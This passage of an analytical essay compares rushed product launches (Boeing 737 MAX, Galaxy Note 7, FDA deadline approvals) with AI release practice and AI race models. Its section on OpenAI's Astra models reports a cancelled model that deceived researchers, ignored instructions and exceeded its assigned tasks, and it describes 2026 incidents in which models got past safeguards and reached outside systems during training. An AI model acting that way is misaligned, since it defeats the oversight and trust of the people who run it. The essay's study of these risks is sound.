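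Managers can't make this calculation if they don't know the risk. The chief project engineer told the committee that when he approved the redesign, he did not know that MCAS used a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had struggled with it. The theory of liability usually treats a firm as one decision-maker that knows how dangerous its product is. At Boeing, the person who approved the redesign lacked information that other employees had, so a larger penalty for the company might have changed little unless it also gave employees a reason to pass on bad news.

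### What Boeing has paid

The criminal case against Boeing concerned deception, not haste. In 2021 the Justice Department charged the company with defrauding the government by misleading regulators about the flight-control system, but agreed not to prosecute if Boeing paid a settlement and met other conditions. Prosecutors decided in 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement, and the company agreed to plead guilty. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal (WTOP News, *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash*, 2026). In May 2025 the department offered a new deal that dropped the charge, and O'Connor approved it in November because he believed he had no authority to refuse.

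He also said the deal failed to secure the accountability needed to keep passengers safe, according to Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026). A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in March 2026. In May it declined to rehear the families' appeals, Curley (2026) reported in *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*.

Under the deal, Boeing pays $444.5 million to the victims' families, or about $1.3 million for each person killed, and a fine of $243.6 million. It must also spend $455 million on its compliance, safety and quality programmes. The credit-rating agency Moody's estimated that Boeing made $12 to $15 million on each MAX before the crashes, so the fine equals the profit on about 16 to 20 aircraft.

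Civil claims continue. In August 2026 a Chicago jury awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations employee who died in the Ethiopian crash, according to CP24's *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim's family* (2026). Finn's *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026) reports that Boeing accepted full responsibility in open court. Law360's *Boeing, UN Worker's Family Set For 3rd Ethiopian Air Trial* describes the case as the third in which a family has asked an Illinois federal jury for damages over that crash.

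Even if every victim's family received $29 million, the total would be about $10 billion, roughly half of Boeing's estimate of its losses by early 2020. Much of the financial pressure on Boeing therefore came from the grounding, which stopped deliveries and left airlines with aircraft they couldn't fly. Southwest alone was reportedly losing about $2.3 million a day, or $67,000 for each of its 34 MAX aircraft. A company would have escaped most of that pressure if regulators could not, or would not, take its product out of use.

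### A phone that failed twice

Samsung put the Galaxy Note 7 on sale on 19 August 2016, four weeks before Apple's iPhone 7. Within two weeks it had 35 reports of batteries overheating or catching fire, and on 2 September it announced a recall of 2.5 million phones. It offered owners replacement phones with batteries from a different supplier, but some of these phones also caught fire, including one aboard an airliner preparing to leave Louisville, Kentucky. Samsung permanently ended production on 11 October.

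Samsung (2017) presented the results of its investigation in January 2017 alongside executives from UL, Exponent and TÜV Rheinland, which had carried out their own investigations. Fortune's *Samsung Explains Why Its Galaxy Note 7 Smartphones Kept Bursting Into Flames* (2017) reported that the company blamed the batteries, but the two suppliers had made different mistakes. In the original phones, the battery casing left too little room in one corner, which bent an electrode and could cause a short circuit. In the replacements, sharp burrs left by welding could pierce the layer separating the electrodes, and some batteries lacked a piece of insulating tape.

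Samsung's findings describe what went wrong inside the batteries but don't establish that anyone hurried. The claim that Samsung rushed comes largely from Bloomberg's *Rush to Take Advantage of a Dull iPhone Started Samsung's Battery Crisis* (2016), whose unnamed sources said that Samsung's managers expected an unexciting iPhone, brought the launch forward and pressed suppliers to meet tighter deadlines. The dates offer only modest support. Samsung announced the Note 7 eleven days earlier in the year than its predecessor, the Note 5, but released it only two days earlier than the Note 5's release date of 21 August.

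The argument that haste caused the failure is stronger for the replacement phones, because they were on sale within weeks of the recall and the second supplier had to increase battery production quickly. If hurried welding caused the burrs, Samsung made the same kind of error under pressure from its customers as it may have made earlier under pressure from Apple. Even if it did not, the second recall shows the risk of choosing a repair before understanding the fault. Samsung had evidence that the first supplier's batteries were dangerous, and it assumed the second's were safe before it had time to find out why the first's had failed.

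Testing more phones before launch might not have revealed the first fault. Samsung put the known failures at about 24 per million phones. At that rate, if 1,000 testers had used the phones in the same way and for as long as customers did, the chance of seeing at least one fire would have been about 2.4 percent. X-raying the batteries or closely inspecting their corners would have been a better use of the time. After the failure, Samsung introduced an eight-point battery safety check.

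### Who was harmed, and how soon anyone knew

| | Boeing 737 MAX | Samsung Galaxy Note 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Main victims | Passengers and crew, who had no part in choosing the aircraft | Mostly owners, through burns and damaged property |
| Main financial losses | Boeing, its suppliers and the airlines | Samsung, more than $5 billion in lost profit |
| Time from first use to first serious failure | 17 months | Days |
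| Time from first use to withdrawal | 22 months | 2 weeks, then again after 7½ weeks |
| Outcome | Grounded for 20 months, then returned with changes | Recalled, then abandoned |

The Note 7's fault appeared sooner than the MAX's because more than a million people were charging the phone every day. Boeing had delivered only a few hundred MAX aircraft when the first one crashed, and a sensor had to fail before MCAS became dangerous. Samsung also learned of its fault from phone fires before anybody died, whereas the first public warning about MCAS was a crash that killed 189 people.

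Both companies knew where their products were. Samsung could offer refunds and send out software that stopped phones from charging, and regulators could ground the MAX. An AI developer can similarly withdraw a model it runs on its own computers, but it can't recall one that other people have downloaded.

Samsung's case is closer than Boeing's to how a market is supposed to work when a product is faulty. Most of the people at risk had bought the phone themselves, they found the fault quickly, and Samsung bore most of the cost. The MAX is a closer analogy for a dangerous AI system in one respect, because its passengers depended on the airlines' choice of aircraft. But passengers can at least refuse to board, while people harmed by somebody else's AI system may have no such choice.

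### The launches nobody investigates

Neither case can establish how much haste raises the risk of failure, because nobody investigates rushed products that work. Suppose researchers collect 20 famous failures and find that 16 followed a rushed launch. They can't interpret that figure without knowing what share of all launches are rushed. If 80 percent are, they should expect 16 even if haste does no harm. If only 40 percent are, rushed products fail six times as often as others.

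A disaster also changes what investigators look for. Nobody has examined 600,000 pages of records on an airliner that never crashed, so managers of other aircraft may also have kept countdown clocks without it being reported. Airbus developed the A320neo in a similar way, putting new engines on an old airframe to win the same customers, and the aircraft has had no similar pair of crashes. However, Airbus moved first and had a different airframe to work with, so this one comparison doesn't settle whether launch pressure contributed to the 737 MAX crashes.

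A fair test needs a sample of products chosen without regard to how they turned out, and a measure of launch pressure recorded before the failures. Drug approvals come close to providing both.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in return has agreed to deadlines for reviewing new drugs. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that these deadlines led approvals to cluster in the weeks just before a deadline. They then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times.

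The drugs approved close to a deadline were more likely to leave the market for safety reasons, with an odds ratio of 5.5. (The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen.) If 2 percent of the other drugs left the market, that ratio would mean about 10 percent of the drugs approved near a deadline did. But withdrawals are rare, so the estimate was very uncertain. Its 95 percent confidence interval ran from 1.3 to 27.8, or from 2.6 to 36 percent in this example. The drugs approved near a deadline were also more likely to later get a black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind, with an odds ratio of 4.4.

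In a published letter, FDA staff objected to errors in the data. Carpenter and colleagues corrected the errors and defended their conclusion. The original odds ratios are therefore better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size. In a later and more detailed paper, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues again linked approvals just before a deadline to more safety problems. They also found signs that deadlines cut short the final stage of deliberation, which would help explain the harm.

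Doubtful drugs may take longer to review and so reach the deadline more often, in which case drugs approved at the deadline would cause more problems even if nobody rushed. Hill and Stein faced a similar difficulty with important proteins, and used laboratories that had less reason to race as a comparison. Drugs approved shortly after a deadline offer a partial check because they also took a long time to review, but reviewers may hold back the most worrying drugs for even longer.

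Research on review speed in general is divided. *The Risk We Bear* (Olson 2008) linked faster reviews to more serious adverse reactions, while *Do Faster Food and Drug Administration Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?* (Grabowski and Wang 2008) found no significant link. These two results and the deadline studies could all be right, because speeding up a review by adding staff differs from rushing it to meet a deadline. A model in which every shorter review is riskier would leave out that difference.

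The deadline studies also measure the effect of pressure on a regulator. They make it more plausible that people let more faults through when they decide under a deadline, but they can't establish that a rival's launch date has the same effect on a firm.

### Competition, recalls and what customers want

Recalls seem a natural way to study competition directly, since companies announce them and regulators list them. *Product Competition, Managerial Discretion, and Manufacturing Recalls in the U.S. Pharmaceutical Industry* (Ball, Shah and Wowak, 2018) uses them to study competition in medicines. As its title suggests, a recall is partly a manager's decision, which makes recalls harder to use as a measure of quality.

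Suppose competition leads a drug maker to cut corners, so its faulty batches rise from 20 to 30 a year. Suppose competition also makes managers more reluctant to lose sales, so they recall half of the faulty batches instead of 80 percent. Recalls then fall from 16 to 15, even though the firm makes more faulty batches and leaves 15 of them on sale instead of 4. Competition could instead increase recalls by making firms more anxious to protect their reputations. Recalls for severe faults are a better guide to quality, because managers have less freedom to ignore such faults, but there are fewer of them to count.

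Other studies have avoided this difficulty by measuring quality without relying on firms' own reports. In *Competition and Product Quality in the Supermarket Industry*, Matsa (2011) used government price surveys to see how often goods were missing from the shelves, which shoppers notice at once and can respond to by going elsewhere. Stores with more competition ran out less often, and competition from Walmart reduced shortages at large chains by about a third.

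The result was very different where customers and the public wanted different things. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State. Garages with more local competitors passed more cars, and a garage that failed a car was more likely to lose the customer if there were others nearby. Drivers wanted a pass, and the people who breathed the exhaust had no influence over which garage drivers chose. Boeing was in a similar position with Southwest, whose contract made extra pilot training expensive for Boeing. In both markets a seller could please its customers by doing less to protect other people, although the garages were not racing to launch a product.

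## Releasing in steps or testing for longer before launch

Samsung had to collect its faulty phones one by one, but a software firm can often fix a fault for every customer by sending out a *patch*, a small change to a program already in use. When faults are easy to fix, releasing early is less risky for the firm and sometimes better for customers too. AI developers who release their models in steps rely on a similar argument, although a model is harder to fix than most software.

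### Why a bigger market gets buggier software

*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006) models a firm that chooses when to release a program and how much to spend on fixing it afterwards. Writing a patch costs about the same whether a thousand customers install it or a million, so a firm in a larger market releases earlier, with more bugs, and spends more on patches. The paper finds that market size has no effect on quality for physical goods.

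The program with 100 faults from the testing example illustrates this, if we ignore the testers' wages. Suppose each day of delay costs the firm $1 of profit per customer. If the product were a machine and each fault cost $1 per customer to repair, the firm should launch when testers are finding only one fault a day. The number of customers doesn't matter, because it multiplies the cost of delay and the cost of repair equally. For software, suppose a patch costs $5,000 to write, and each fault also loses the firm 50 cents of goodwill per customer before the patch arrives.

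| Customers | Machine | Software |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Day 32, 20 faults left | Day 32, 20 faults left |
| 100,000 | Day 32, 20 faults left | Day 20, 36 faults left |
| 1 million | Day 32, 20 faults left | Day 19, 40 faults left |

The loss of goodwill grows with the number of customers, which limits the effect. Without that loss, the software firm with 100,000 customers would skip testing and release at once.

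Arora and colleagues also conclude that a software monopolist releases later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. This is because the monopolist's price keeps some people from buying, so the firm spreads the cost of each patch over too few users.

Suppose the firm with 10,000 customers would have 20,000 if the program were free, and those 20,000 people would value a day's use at $1 each on average. Each day of delay then costs society $20,000, and each fault costs it $15,000. The best plan for society is to release after 26 days with 27 faults, but the firm, a monopolist, waits 32 days.

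This comparison counts only effects on the firm and its users. If each fault also did $25,000 of harm to outsiders, the best outcome for society would be 46 days of testing, with 10 faults remaining. The ranking in the example reverses once harm to outsiders exceeds $5,000 per fault, so the result doesn't support releasing a dangerous product early.

In an earlier version of the work, Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003) added a competitor. The firm whose product customers value more always enters earlier than a monopolist would. Its product has more bugs at first, but customers can use it sooner and receive better support afterwards. Competition also seems to affect repairs. Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010), in *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, found that the time a vendor takes to patch a flaw depends on rivals with the same flaw, and even on firms in other markets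 that share it.

### Testing after the launch

A firm that keeps testing its software after launch can release it sooner and still have fewer failures and lower expected costs, according to *Postrelease Testing and Software Release Policy for Enterprise-Level Systems* (Jiang, Sarkar and Jacob, 2012).

A cost formula from Roy and Bagchi (2004), in *The Development, Testing, and Release of Software Systems in the Internet Age*, helps to explain how an earlier release can go with better reliability. Let n be the number of faults left, λ the rate at which testers find each one, and ρ the lower rate at which customers do. Testing costs v a day, and w is the extra cost when a customer finds a fault before the testers. The formula implies that testing should continue until λwn = v, whatever the release date. The firm should release on the day R when

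g′(R) = [ρ/(λ + ρ)]·(λwn(R) − v),

where g′(R) is what one more day's delay costs in lost sales. The fraction makes the right side small, because testers will still get to most of the remaining faults before customers do. Delay therefore saves the firm much less than it did when testing stopped at launch.

Suppose a firm has the costs from the testing example, including wages, and its daily cost of lost sales starts at zero and rises by $500 each day. Customers find each fault at two-fifths of the testers' rate. If the firm stops testing at launch, it should release after 19 days with 39 faults left, all of which customers eventually meet. If it keeps testing after launch, it should release after 11 days with 58 faults left and test until day 26. Customers then meet only 31 faults, and the total cost falls from about $767,000 to $700,000.

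Roy and Bagchi assume that patching is almost free and that every fault does the same damage. Their result would therefore not be reassuring if one of the 58 faults could kill someone in the first week.

Customers can find faults that testers miss. August and Niculescu (2013), in *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting*, note that testers often can't reproduce faults that depend on a customer's own setup, and that Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, received 2.5 million crash reports a day. A fault that customers report soon after release also does less damage, because few people have the program yet. But if processing reports costs a lot compared with the loss of goodwill, a firm with less disciplined methods may do better to release later if its customers report more faults.

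A firm can also store up finished improvements and release them together as a new version. In simulations of two firms that do this, the timing depends on how similar customers find their products. If the products are close substitutes, each firm hurries to release first. If tastes differ moderately, one firm holds back at times. If tastes differ a lot, the leader invests more and the laggard invests less. Raising the cost of a release can make releases more frequent, because the firms compete harder for the lead. A testing requirement that adds a fixed cost to each version might therefore fail to slow a close race.

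### Repairing an AI model

Releasing first and repairing later works well when faults appear quickly, somebody reports them, the firm can repair every copy, and little harm happens in the meantime.

Even ordinary software may not meet the first condition. *Modeling the Incidence of Postrelease Errors in Software* presents a model in which finding a third of a system's errors probably takes testing for more than half of its useful life. AI models often have short useful lives. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, 11 weeks later. A developer may replace a model before its rarer faults have surfaced, without knowing whether the new one has them too.

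Reporting is a bigger problem. A program that crashes can send a report automatically, but a model that gives someone dangerous help produces no error to trigger one, and the person who got the help has no reason to complain. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can monitor use for such cases, although it has to know roughly what to look for.

A developer that runs the model itself can also repair it for everyone. *The effect of liability and patch release on software security* finds that patches can raise welfare if they cost the vendor little to develop or customers little to install. Users of a hosted model have nothing to install. However, some protection costs more as use grows, and in that respect an AI service is closer to the machine in the table than to the software. For example, OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent to its computing, according to Constantin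 (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

None of this works for an *open-weight* model, one that anyone can download and run, because the developer can publish a safer version but can't recall the old copies. Most users want a patch for an ordinary security flaw, but if the fault is that a model will help plan an attack, the people who want that help will refuse the patch. Outside researchers can study an open-weight model more freely and may find faults sooner, but that helps less when nobody can withdraw the faulty copies. An open-weight release therefore needs more testing before launch than a hosted release of the same model.

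### The case for releasing in steps

OpenAI calls its approach *iterative deployment*. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that a gradual transition gives people and governments time to understand AI, adapt to it and regulate it while the stakes are relatively low. He also argued that it lets developers learn from experience, so that they don't have only one chance to get a very powerful system right. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI added that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. On this view, keeping models secret for years would itself be dangerous, because the public would encounter a far more capable system all at once.

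Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, criticised the 2025 document when it appeared. OpenAI had described its cautious handling of GPT-2 in 2019 as the product of an outdated view. Brundage replied that the staged release of GPT-2 was already iterative deployment. He also objected that the document put the burden of proof on people with concerns, so that OpenAI would keep releasing models unless somebody had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

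I find the argument for learning by release convincing for faults that grow gradually from one model to the next. It is weaker for a dangerous ability that the previous model lacked, since users of that model could not have reported it. The argument also leaves out how rivals respond to a release. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google hurried to release its own chatbot, so a faster race may have used up some of the time that society gained to adapt.

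In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model's replies flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and changed the model's standing instructions two days later. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Few makers of physical products could undo a launch within a week.

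OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives less reason to trust the tests. The update did well in automated tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery and released the update. It also suspected that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had contributed to the fault. If so, asking more users for the same ratings would hardly have exposed it. More weeks of the same tests might also have missed the fault, but a test for flattery probably would have caught it.

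### Days instead of months

Two weeks before the GPT-4o update, Cristina Criddle reported in the Financial Times that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to test new models for safety, down from months. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one said that some dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing. Criddle's sources, most of them unnamed, blamed competition. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

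Both accounts can be right, because an automated test can do in an hour what once took a person a week, so the amount of testing has fallen less than the time spent on it. But automation saves time mainly in testing for dangers that somebody has already thought of, and a danger that takes experts two months to notice is probably not one of those. Some of the newspaper's sources also worried that OpenAI was testing earlier checkpoints instead of the released models.

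Developers' written policies also make allowances for competition. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to first confirm that the risks have changed, then publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it doesn't meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

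Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. (Earlier versions had already let it lower its required safeguards if a rival was about to cross a danger threshold without equivalent ones.)

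If two developers each test for 12 weeks and a third releases a similar model after 4, a clause like OpenAI's could let the first two cut their testing to just over 4 weeks, if the other conditions held, because they would still be more careful than the third. The least careful developer would then in effect set the standard for all three. A clause that requires a developer to pause only if it has a lead has a different weakness. When two developers are level, neither has to pause, and that is when each has most reason to hurry.

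The reasoning behind such clauses is that one developer's restraint achieves little if a rival's model is already dangerous. This is plausible for misuse, because a criminal refused by one model can try another. The argument is much weaker for accidents. If each of two models has an independent 1 percent chance of escaping its developer's control, releasing the second raises the total risk of an escape from 1 percent to almost 2 percent.

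OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The company was strengthening its monitoring and adding safeguards earlier in development.

### Astra and the version OpenAI held back

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model at this level can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra first to selected customers, including some in cybersecurity. Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reported that other paying customers would follow, but not people on the free or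 cheapest plans.

The first stage was short. OpenAI promised wider access "over the coming days" in its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*. A few days with a limited group could expose an obvious fault like GPT-4o's flattery, but would probably miss a rare one. The post also describes a new test of whether a model will exceed its authority when given a difficult or impossible task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so 48 percent of the time, while Astra never did.

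Later that month OpenAI cancelled the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which draws on a Wall Street Journal report, says that the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI put it more mildly, saying that the model was not as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization". The previous version had scored perfectly on a test of much the same thing, but that performance did not carry over to GPT-6.1 Astra.

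Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, at most seven weeks after the launch it replaced and days before Anthropic's stock market debut. OpenAI rates the model Critical for cybersecurity. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that Astra is also the company's first public model rated High for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI responded by extending its monitoring and tightening its filters for dangerous requests.

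The cancellation is good evidence that a developer in a close race will sometimes give up a launch. But businesses don't want an agent that exceeds its permissions or misreports what it has done, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold the model back. The cancellation is weaker evidence of how a developer would handle a fault that harmed only third parties.

### Harm before the launch date

In several incidents in 2026, models from more than one developer got past their safeguards or reached outside systems during training or testing before launch, as in the break-in at Hugging Face. A patch after release comes too late to prevent such incidents. Longer testing doesn't prevent them either, and if the model is poorly isolated, each extra week gives it another chance to do damage.

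Developers also use models internally before selling them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a separate section on internal deployment and also describes a simulation, based on the company's own coding traffic, that forecasts how the model might misbehave. Developers can use such simulations to learn about a model in use without releasing it, if the internal work resembles what customers will do.

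Exposure can therefore begin before launch. A race model that counts risk only from launch would assign no risk to the weeks before it, and would count better isolation during training only as a delay. OpenAI, however, did change how it isolates models during training. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reported that the company paused some training for two weeks in the summer, and that Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said work would stay stopped for as long as it took to meet the new requirements. After a later pause, according to Bloomberg, OpenAI resumed training its most capable models only once it had cut off their internet access.

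By December OpenAI was proposing shared limits, with thresholds at which developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before building more capable systems. An AI-assisted news summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), reports OpenAI's argument that a laboratory holding back alone can lose ground to competitors. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. One proposed measure of progress, to be used alongside other tests, is *perplexity*, which captures how well a model predicts text. The other tests would be important because a model's skill at predicting text is only loosely related to whether it will stay inside a test environment. OpenAI has not yet proposed where the first threshold should lie or what a developer would have to do to pass it.

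## AI race models built on patent races

AI race models based on patent races can be used to examine OpenAI's argument that a laboratory loses ground if it holds back alone.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early model of this kind, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. In their model, the value of finishing first can lead developers to sacrifice safety. Fudenberg and Koh note, however, that each developer makes one decision and can't revise it. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) instead models a race that unfolds over time, in which competitors that wait can learn more before using a risky technology.

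### Dividing resources between speed and safety

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of finishing first, and safety, which lowers the chance of "doom" but delays AGI's arrival.

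In these models, splitting the same total resources among more firms brings AGI sooner but raises the risk. Beyond a critical number of firms, all of them keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether this raises or lowers the risk depends on whether the number of firms is above or below that critical number.

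An invented example shows how these results can arise. Suppose AGI would arrive at a hazard rate of 0.2 a year if the firms put all their resources into speed, and 0.1 if they put in half. The chance that it causes a disaster equals the share of resources the winner spent on speed. The winner gains 100 if there is no disaster, and every firm loses 100 if there is one, whoever caused it. The interest rate is 5 percent.

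| Number of firms | Chance of disaster when AGI arrives | Each firm's expected payoff | Chance of disaster if every firm's resources double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.3% | 26.8 | 15.5% |
| 2 | 23.2% | 7.3 | 22.4% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 0 | 25.0% |
| 4 | 25.9% | −3.8 | 26.3% |
| 5 | 26.5% | −6.1 | 27.2% |

Working more carefully takes a firm more time, and if it has rivals, it may also lose the prize to one of them, as in the memoryless patent race. Each firm therefore spends more on speed than it would without rivals.

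With four firms, each has an 18.5 percent chance of winning safely once AGI arrives and a 25.9 percent chance of suffering a disaster, so each expects to lose from its arrival. But a firm that quit while the other three carried on would expect to lose 11.4 instead of 3.8, because it would still be exposed to their disasters and would have given up its chance of the prize. Dziuda gives the same explanation in an account by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where she and Bueno de Mesquita work.

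Extra resources shorten the wait for AGI. When the firms expect to gain from AGI, a shorter wait gives them less reason to hurry, so they spend a larger share on safety. When they expect to lose, holding back benefits them partly by postponing the loss. Extra resources bring the loss closer anyway, so holding back achieves less and the firms spend a larger share on speed. A limit on computing power could therefore make a race between two firms more dangerous and a race between five less dangerous.

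If a common rule held all four firms to spending 8.5 percent of their resources on speed, each would expect to gain 3.6 instead of losing 3.8. Bueno de Mesquita suggests this may explain why some AI companies ask for regulation while spending heavily on the race. He and his colleagues also find that a firm may benefit from credibly committing to go slower, because its rivals then slow down too, and that a cautious public project could have a similar effect.

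The finding about the number of firms depends on how the race works. In an earlier model by Polborn (2025), all competitors end up equally reckless. Their level of recklessness depends only on the most reckless competitor, and it falls as competitors are added. Loury disagreed with Lee and Wilde in much the same way about whether rivals make a firm work harder.

### When the size of the disaster makes no difference

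Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the prospect of even a very large disaster won't make firms wait if every competitor would suffer equally. Tan starts from a preemption race, in which a firm moves once leading is worth as much as following.

Suppose that leading is worth 40 to a firm and following is worth 5, before counting the risk of a disaster that lowers each firm's expected payoff by 100 whichever firm deploys. With that risk included, leading is worth −60 and following is worth −95. Leading is still better by 35, so the firm deploys on the same date as it would without the risk. Tan calls the conditions under which firms deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and finds that a more harmful disaster makes the region larger.

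Liability can change when a firm deploys because only the firm that deploys bears it. In Tan's two-firm model, liability eliminates the suicide region once it equals the combined loss to both firms. Sharing the prize with the loser can also eliminate the region, because being first then matters less. But few firms could pay liability on that scale after a catastrophe, which is the problem Shavell described.

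The disaster cancels out only if the rival would deploy an equally dangerous system anyway. If the first firm's delay also leads the rival to wait, or gives both time to make their systems safer, following is less risky than leading and the disaster no longer cancels out. Tan contrasts this result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which developers decide whether to race at all and a large enough danger can keep them cooperating.

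### The value of a month

Gan estimates how much competition might speed up a race among three laboratories. The race covers a *takeoff period*, which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory uses a fixed 5 percent of its computing for safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers.

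Delay gives safety researchers more time to learn, which makes every later model less dangerous, but it also keeps existing models in use for longer before the takeoff period ends. Gan combines the two effects in the *value of a month*, the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard. The cumulative hazard is the hazard rate added up over the whole period. A cumulative hazard of H gives a probability of disaster of 1 − e^(−H), so 1.39 gives 75 percent. At racing speed, the value of a month is 8.3 percent, enough to lower the probability of disaster from 75 to about 73 percent.

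A common rule that maximised the laboratories' joint payoff would slow all three until another month of delay was worth only 0.25 percent, the monthly interest rate. A single laboratory has a stronger reason to hurry, because each month it saves brings the same 0.25 percent in interest plus 2.5 percent in better odds of winning the prize. Slowing down alone also removes only a third of the danger that all three would remove by slowing together. It therefore keeps speeding up until the value of a month's delay by all three reaches three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent.

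Interest accounts for 0.25 percentage points of that 8.3 percent, the danger each laboratory ignores accounts for 0.5, and the contest for the prize accounts for 7.5. The table shows what happens when Gan removes the ignored danger and the contest, separately and together. The figure of 37 months in the third row comes from applying Gan's formula to the research share.

| Situation | Share of computing spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of disaster |
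|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No contest for the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Contest, but no danger ignored | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

When Gan removes the contest first, that step achieves 91 percent of the reduction in risk. When Gan first makes each laboratory count all the danger it adds, removing the contest achieves only 39 percent. The effects of the contest and the uncounted danger multiply each other, so any single figure for the contest's share, such as the 65 percent average, depends on the method as much as on the race.

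In Gan's model, requiring every laboratory to spend 25 percent of its computing on safety lowers the probability of disaster from 75.0 to 53.6 percent. With the same safety spending and a common rule on speed, the probability is 4.1 percent. The requirement alone lowers the probability less partly because the racing laboratories respond by raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent of their computing. That leaves no computing for customers, which laboratories accept only because the model gives their revenue no value, so it probably exaggerates this response.

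If one laboratory alone slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability of disaster falls to 57 percent. Gan also considers the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so in the model it can lower risk without slowing the race.

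In Gan's model, the laboratories would slow to the common pace on their own if they all published their discoveries about capabilities immediately, because none could get ahead. Gan acknowledges that real publication is late and incomplete, and that it also helps foreign rivals. The only hazard in the model is loss of control over AI, so the result does not account for criminal misuse of open-weight models.

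### What Gan assumes

The 18 months and the 75 percent are inputs to the model. Gan takes both, and the number of companies, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing laboratories spend half their computing on capability research, and sets the strength of the contest to produce that share. The model calculates how far a common rule would change that outcome.

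The 69-month figure also depends on computing power doubling every six months throughout, which would multiply it by about 2,900. Because of this growth, the laboratories can cut their research share by a factor of about 800 and still finish in less than four times as long. A common rule that slowed investment in data centres would change that figure.

For some inputs, no strength of contest makes the laboratories choose the assumed 50 percent. This happens if:

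- the takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months;
- the probability of disaster at full speed is below about 11.8 percent;
- a 12-month pause for safety research would leave that probability above about 49 percent, instead of the assumed 40;
- more than about 79 percent of the danger comes from having capable models in use, as opposed to training new ones.

Short takeoffs cause trouble because they pack the same total danger into fewer months, which gives the laboratories a stronger reason to hurry and shorten their exposure to it. At low levels of danger, interest and the ignored danger are enough to push the laboratories past 50 percent without any contest. The surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have medians of 5 to 10 percent, below the limit, although they don't ask about a full-speed takeoff. At a full-speed risk of 25 percent, the model still works, but removing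 the contest first achieves 69 percent of the possible risk reduction instead of 91 percent.

### Racing against a moving safety threshold

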